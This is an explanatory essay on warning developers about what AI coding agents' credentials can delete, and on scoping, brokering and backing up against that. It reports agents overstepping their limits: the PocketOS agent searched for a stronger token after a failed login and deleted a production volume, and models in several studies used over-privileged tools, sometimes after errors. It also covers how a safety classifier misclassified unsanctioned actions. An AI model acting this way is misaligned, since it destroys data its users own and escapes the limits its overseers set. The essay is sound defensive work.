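None of these studies tested a warning about what an agent's credentials can delete, so they don't show whether naming the database makes a developer more likely to act, or whether such a warning still works after a month of daily use. Researchers could adapt the design of Cao (2020), in which 1,780 people in ten countries installed an app that recorded for 30 days which permission requests they granted and denied, and surveyed them along the way. Until someone runs a study like this on coding agents, the advice that follows rests on analogy to these studies.

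### When to warn

A warning can reach the user at four moments:

| Moment | Who can give the warning | What the user can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token creation | The provider | Choose a narrower token, or not create one | The user may not expect an agent to find it |
| Session start | The checking tool | Move the credential before the agent runs | The user has no specific action to judge, and the warning repeats |
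| First use of the credential | A program between the agent and the service | Compare the credential with the task | A direct request can bypass the program |
| The destructive call | The service, or a program in between | Stop one deletion of one named resource | It is the last chance, and nobody may be watching |

Research doesn't clearly show whether early or late warnings work better. Felt and colleagues note that Android warned users at installation because its designers feared that frequent prompts would train people to press "OK". But people dismissed the early warning too, and it came before they could see why the app needed each permission.

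Financial Express also reports Crane's claim that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. The claim supports warning users when they create a token. It is plausible, but people tend to overstate how they respond to warnings. In the Android survey, 57% said they had decided against an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked for details in person, only 20% could give any.

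Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token form didn't make the right scope obvious, and says the company will look at it again. Clearer text would help, but the preselected option may matter more. When Firefox offered to remember a certificate exception permanently, with the box already ticked, people unticked it only about a fifth of the time. If a token form starts with the broadest scope selected, many users will probably leave it there. The form should start with the narrowest scope selected, or none, and show what each scope can delete.

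A warning when the agent first used the token would have helped PocketOS little more than one at the destructive call. In Crane's account, the agent found the token and then sent the deletion, so the deletion was probably its first use of the token.

Crane also complained that the API didn't ask for a confirmation, such as typing "DELETE". That step would make a person stop, but an agent can type the word itself. A confirmation protects the data only if a person has to give it through a channel the agent can't use. Abdelwahab says Railway's own chat assistant works this way, staging every destructive operation for the user to review before anything changes.

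For a checking tool, session start is the best of the four because the tool doesn't need the provider's cooperation or have to intercept every request, and the user can still move the credential before the agent sees it. Blocking the destructive call is a useful second layer where the agent has to go through a program that can enforce the block.

### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose the tool finds `deploy-agent`'s key, which can reach the `orders` database through the role `db-admin`. The company has a manual snapshot of the database that is 30 days old, and the agent has no permission to delete it. A vague tool might print this:

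```
HIGH: administrator access
```

This has the same fault as Android's headings. It gives a category and leaves the user to guess the consequence. It also isn't quite true, because `db-admin` isn't a full administrator. A better version would be:

```
The agent can delete the production database "orders".

You would lose all changes since the snapshot of 7 September (30 days), with no time to undo the deletion. The agent could delete the data using the key "deploy-agent" in `~/.aws/credentials`, through the role "db-admin".

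[Enter]  Start without this key
[k]      Keep the key for this session
```

The first line of the warning has to make sense on its own. Nearly half of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, which is only enough time to read one short sentence. That sentence should name the resource and what could happen to it, with the technical details after it.

The warning gives the loss in days because the user can judge what 30 days of orders are worth. The "Time to undo" line reads "none" because the snapshot only brings back older data. For a Railway volume, that line would read "48 hours".

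The last two lines give the user a next step, which a warning of "administrator access" alone would not. "Start without this key" works only if the launcher can keep the key out of the agent's environment. If it can't, the tool should print the exact change the user needs to make. If the task needs some database access, the lasting fix is a narrower credential.

When the verdict is unknown, the warning should say so, because a user who investigates a confident warning and finds it wrong will trust the next one less. For a fine-grained GitHub token, the first line might be "Could not check whether the agent can delete the repository `billing`", followed by the reason and the worst case. The tool should show either message to the user but keep it out of the agent's input, because the message describes a way to reach the data.

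### Informing, asking and refusing

The tool can inform the user and carry on, ask the user to choose, or refuse to start the agent with the credential.

Informing costs the user least and probably changes least. It suits losses that the owner can reverse, and a single line is enough.

Asking the user makes sense when they know something the tool doesn't, such as whether `orders` holds real customers or test data. Obsidian Security's *When an AI Agent Deletes Your Database* (2026) argues that approval prompts often ask someone to allow a command without showing which environment it will reach, even though the decision depends on that. Obsidian sells an alternative to such prompts, but the point is sound and is another reason to name the database.

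What happens when a user ignores the question matters as much as what it asks. If users acted on warnings only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, the $20 warning in the previous section's example would be worth $2.72, less than the $3 it costs to read. The example above therefore makes the safe choice the default, so a user who presses Enter without reading loses access to a key but keeps the database. Some users will learn to press `k` just as automatically, so the default mostly delays the problem.

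The tool could make `k` harder to choose by requiring the user to type `orders` to keep the key. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested dialogs that drew attention to the important information, some of which temporarily blocked the dangerous choice. Akhawe and Felt's results on extra clicks are discouraging, but they allow that extra effort might start to deter people above some level.

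Blocking the action protects users even if they ignore warnings. When an attack is certain, browsers show an error page that the user can't bypass. A credential check should refuse access only when the result is clear, the loss would be permanent and the task doesn't need the access. If it refuses too often, people will switch it off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

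If the tool asks a question during an unattended run, such as a nightly job, the job could hang or, worse, continue on a default that nobody chose for this purpose. The tool should detect that no person is present and apply a rule that the owner set in advance, such as starting without the credential, or stopping and sending the same warning to a named person. If the tool removes the credential and the job then fails, the owner loses a night's work but can run the job again.

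Anthropic's auto mode makes a similar distinction. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent hands over to the user, or terminates if the run is unattended.

The classifier doesn't replace a credential check. Anthropic designed it to block an agent that searches for other tokens after a login fails, as the agent at PocketOS did. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. An agent that can't reach the credential can't use it to delete the database, even if the classifier makes this mistake.

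### Showing only what changed

Most developers' credentials change slowly, so a full report at every session start would be nearly the same each time. A tool can instead save the findings the user has accepted, called a baseline, and show only differences from it.

Suppose a developer has eight findings and starts ten sessions a day. Over 20 working days, full reports would show findings 1,600 times. If three new findings appeared in that period, a tool with a baseline would show the original eight and the three new ones once each, for a total of 11.

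New findings are also easier to notice on their own than in a full report, where each would appear below eight familiar ones. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its contents changed. In a later experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the proportion who noticed to a third.

Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. If the tool compares only the credentials, it won't warn the user when a staging volume becomes a production volume, although the same key can now do far more damage. It should compare the principal, the action, the resource, the possible loss and the time to undo it. It shouldn't compare the secret itself, because every old warning would then return whenever a token was replaced by one with the same permissions. It can also group resources whose loss wouldn't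 matter, so that it doesn't report every new staging volume.

A baseline can also permanently hide a dangerous credential. If Crane had installed such a tool and accepted its first report without reading it, the baseline would have included his token, and the tool would have displayed nothing on the day of the deletion. The first report is the longest the user will see, and it arrives when they are trying to get the agent started.

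Anthropic's figures show how easily people accept too much. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line tool had written a rule that lets at least some shell commands run without a prompt. The rule covered every shell command for 5% of users and a whole programming language, such as Python, for another 43%. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent because a script can run anything. Auto mode now ignores rules that broad. A credential check should likewise refuse to save an acceptance such as "everything this key can do".

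A few other limits would make a baseline safer:

- The user accepts findings one at a time, and has to give a reason for any that could permanently destroy production data.
- Each acceptance expires, for example after 30 days. In the example above, this would add about eight findings a month, far fewer than the 1,600 in the full reports.
- Every session shows a count, such as "8 accepted risks, 1 involving production", so that silence never looks like safety.
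- The tool keeps the baseline where the agent can't edit it.

Users will get used to the count and stop noticing it. The expiry dates matter more, because each finding appears in full again when its date passes.

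## Replacing a credential that can delete too much

Keeping a dangerous key for one more session only postpones the problem. The lasting fix is a credential that allows the task and as little else as possible. The permissions to remove are the excess, meaning those the agent holds minus those the task needs:

```
excess  = held − needed
missing = needed − held
```

A check of the authority an agent holds has to include what it can do indirectly. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) define effective authority as every operation the agent can cause on any resource, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach.

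Suppose the agent's task is to upload product photos to `acme-uploads` with `deploy-agent`'s key. The task requires only `s3:PutObject` on the bucket's contents, so the key doesn't need the rest of `s3:*`, the permission to delete staging volumes or the route to `db-admin`. Even without them, the key could destroy existing photos by overwriting them unless the bucket has versioning on.

The hard part is estimating which permissions the task needs. An estimate that is too broad leaves a dangerous permission in place, while one that is too narrow makes the task fail, and a developer whose tasks keep failing will go back to the old key.

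### Estimating what a task needs

The tool the agent runs could declare its own needs. CLI Agent Spec's *Credential Scope Declaration Absence* proposes that every command in a command-line tool carry a machine-readable list called `required_scopes`. A second command, `check-permissions`, would compare that list with the credential's scopes. For a command that lists a repository's issues, the reply might include:

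```json
{
  "required_scopes": ["repo:read"],
  "active_scopes": ["repo:read", "repo:write"],
  "over_privileged": true
}
```

The proposal scores tools from 0 to 3. A tool that declares nothing gets 0, one whose documentation lists the scopes gets 1, one with a machine-readable list gets 2, and one that also warns about excess scopes gets 3. GitHub's own tool, `gh`, is the example of a tool with no machine-readable list. Users of such a tool have to work out the scopes from the service's API documentation.

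The idea has problems even if tools adopt it. `over_privileged` would be true both for a token that can edit code and for one that can delete the repository, so a deletion check would still have to compare the excess permissions with its catalogue. The comparison also needs the token's active scopes, which GitHub doesn't return for fine-grained tokens, the kind the proposal recommends. An agent also picks its commands as it works, so nobody has the full list of commands at the start.

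The owner can also choose permissions from a log of past use, which requires no help from the tool's author. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. Removing everything unused would greatly shrink most credentials, but it would also remove permissions that people need rarely but urgently, such as restoring a backup. A log can also make an unnecessary permission look necessary. After the deletion at PocketOS, a log of the token's activity would have shown `volumeDelete` in use. The three researchers would therefore have the owner review any permission that keeps recurring, since repeated use doesn't show that the permission is safe to hold permanently.

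The third source is the task description. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called AuthBench, leading models that infer permissions from a task both withhold access it needs and grant access it doesn't. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAUTH, a system that authorizes only the operations a task implies. If the description is too vague, PAUTH blocks the call or asks the user. "Delete the old backups", for example, doesn't identify which backups are old.

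### A test of task-based scoping

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how well a program can choose permissions from a task description. The study used 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

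The full design has three layers. A role ceiling limits each department to a fixed set of permissions, the trained classifier picks the ones the task needs, and a few rules remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending outside email. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured how much of the total weight each layer removed, compared with giving every task all 15 permissions.

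| Layers in use | Weighted exposure removed | Test tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is a good reason to scope by task instead of by job. The 84.4% is inflated, though, because it counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

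Before the experiments, Noyan decided that, for real use, fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission and average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needs) should be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples instead of training, came closer to meeting the first, with 11% of tasks losing a needed permission. But it granted an unnecessary permission on 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large at the same thresholds.

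The combination rules never fired on the classifier's output. Without the classifier, they cut three departments' weighted permissions by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

All the tasks were benign, so the test didn't show what happens when an attacker plants text in the description to get more access. The permissions that Noyan discusses individually are mostly for reading and sending data, so the result is only indirect evidence about deletion. For now, an estimate like this seems better suited to a warning ("this task probably doesn't need the database key") than to automatic removal, because a mistaken warning does much less harm than a failed task.

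### Two figures on over-privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa quote two figures from other studies to show how common excess permissions are. Both figures measure something narrower than they first appear to.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 447,238 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs such as testing new code, in 213,854 repositories. It found that 99.8% were over-privileged, meaning they could write to the repository when, in the researchers' view, reading was enough. GitHub gave workflows write access by default at the time, whereas GitLab's equivalent did not. The figure therefore mostly shows that people keep the default. The researchers also held that such jobs generally shouldn't change code at all, so a workflow that commits files on purpose would presumably count as over-privileged too.

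In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents choose between ordinary and more powerful tools. They gave eleven models 544 simulated scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task. For example, to change an employee's manager, the agent could use the normal HR system or write directly to the database. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, and the agent had up to five turns. The share of scenarios in which a model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, and was above 30% for six of the eleven models.

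GPT-5.2 usually chose a powerful tool after an error. It chose one first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, the PocketOS agent ran into a credential mismatch and then looked for a stronger token.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. Some rates differed widely from the original ones, such as 12.9% instead of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also noticed that the measure does not count cases where an agent turns to a powerful tool after each ordinary one has failed once, even though a second try would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

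They then added a note to each tool description stating how much privilege the tool carried. With most models, this mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. Combining the notes with an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such notes complement enforcement but can't replace it.

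General safety training may not help either. When Yang and colleagues trained one model to refuse harmful requests, its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. These results come from simulations, and several of the models are no longer the newest. *FORTIS* (2026) tests later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes the FORTIS result as substantial over-privilege. If an agent has access to both a narrow credential and a broad one, the user shouldn't count on it to choose the narrow one.

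### Narrower and brokered credentials

The simplest replacement is a narrower token. In an example from Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, an agent connects to GitHub with a classic token that has the `repo` scope. The agent can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarize one repository's open issues, it needs two read-only tools, and a fine-grained token with read access to that repository is enough. But if the user next asks it to fix a failing build, the agent has to write code, so it needs another token.

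For the photo uploads, `deploy-agent`'s three-statement policy could shrink to this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-uploads/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

Other programs may depend on the old policy, so the company would normally create a new user for the agent instead of editing `deploy-agent`. It can simulate the upload and the destructive actions before giving the agent the new key. It must also move the old key out of the agent's reach, because the agent can use any key it finds.

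A short-lived session avoids creating a permanent key for each task. On AWS, the program that launches the agent can assume a role and attach a session policy that allows only the upload. GitHub Apps can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Expiry limits how long a leaked or forgotten token works, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so the restriction on actions matters more. The agent also mustn't have access to the credential that creates the sessions, or it could create one without the restriction.

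Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa go further and propose letting the agent request extra permissions in the middle of a task, at a cost that rises with the permission's power. In their illustrative simulation, an agent fixing a build holds write access for 6 minutes instead of 20. The notes that Parkinson and colleagues tested gave each tool a cost from 1 to 10, and most models responded to the notes, but the agents had no budget to spend, so the test doesn't show how agents would behave if they lost their extra permissions after using up a budget.

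Some services ask the user to choose at login what an agent can access. Abdelwahab describes how a user of Railway's remote MCP server signs in through a browser and selects workspaces and projects. This login leaves no token on disk, and the server issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. His conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. If staging and production are environments in the same project, selecting that project gives the agent access to both. An agent with a shell could also bypass the server by using an old token from a file.

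A broker is a separate program that adds the credential to a request after the agent names the service it wants to call, so the agent never receives the secret. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their company's own broker with 16 probes. They looked for the secret in places such as environment variables and files, and checked whether the broker sent it to unrelated websites. All 16 probes gave the expected result. The test was small and run by the vendor, but it supports the narrow claim that an agent can use a credential without being able to read it.

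Hiding the secret does little about excess permissions. On the researchers' own risk scale, the score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15. A broker that forwards every request will also forward deletions, so to prevent them it has to check each request against a list of permitted operations.

### When every token can delete

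Some platforms offer no token that fits, as with Railway and PocketOS's domain work. The user then has four options, none of them free:

- Do the task by hand and keep the token where the agent can't read it. This suits rare tasks such as adding a domain.
- Put a broker in front of the platform and allow only the operations the task needs. On Railway, the broker has to read the body of each request, because the API uses one address for everything and only the body distinguishes adding a domain from `volumeDelete`. It should reject any request that contains an operation not on its list.
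- Move production to a separate account or project that the token can't reach. This protects production during staging work, but not when the task itself is in production.
- Accept the risk and keep a backup that the token can't delete.

### Whether enforcement makes the check unnecessary

If a company already gives each agent only the permissions its task needs, checking credentials beforehand may add little. In the best case, the agent runs in a fresh container with one newly issued, narrow token, so a search would find little and an occasional check would be enough.

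It is hard for a company to know that it is in this position. An enforcement system limits only the access that passes through it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's guarantees hold only if every route the agent can use passes through the system that issues credentials, which they call their most demanding assumption. Logins stored inside tools and tokens kept by a tool server fall outside that system, as would a token in an old project file. The company has to find such credentials and learn what they permit before it can remove them or bring them under control.

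A system can also enforce the wrong limit. If an administrator sets a role ceiling that includes deleting databases, the system will allow it. Comparing each credential's actual permissions with the intended limit can reveal the mistake before an agent uses the credential.

### Checking compared with other safeguards

Three other safeguards protect stored data at a later point: soft delete, separately held backups, and approval at the moment of deletion.

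| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and replacing credentials | Deletions with access the task didn't need | Mistakes with access the task does need, and credentials the search missed |
| Soft delete | Permanent loss, if the owner notices in time | Overwritten data, deletions inside a database, and the outage before recovery |
| Separately held backups | Permanent loss of older data, however it happened | Changes since the last backup, and the time it takes to restore |
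| Approval at deletion | A deletion that a person recognizes as wrong | Requests that go around the approval step, and approvals given out of habit |

Soft delete is the easiest option for the user because it interrupts nobody. Railway's 48-hour window would probably have turned the PocketOS deletion into a short outage. It would not help if an agent dropped a database's tables, because the volume itself would not have been deleted.

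Approval has an advantage over a check before the session because the exact action and target are known when approval is requested. For this reason, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that systems should authorize each tool call separately instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. Kenney and colleagues also recommend human approval for deletions and changes to production. In the July case, where an agent gave Prisma the production database's address, an approval prompt naming that database could have prevented the loss even though the agent's access was deliberate.

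Such a prompt appears only if the system recognizes the command as destructive, and `prisma migrate diff` sounds like a harmless comparison. The agent also has to use the system that shows the prompt. Railway already let users review changes in the dashboard before deploying them, but the PocketOS agent called the API directly.

A company that can adopt only one of the four should probably start with separately held backups. They work even if nobody foresaw how the data would be lost, and they cover overwriting as well as deletion. They have to be recent, unlike PocketOS's three-month-old copy, and someone has to test that they restore. "Separately held" here means that no credential within the agent's reach can delete them, which the company can verify with the same credential check.
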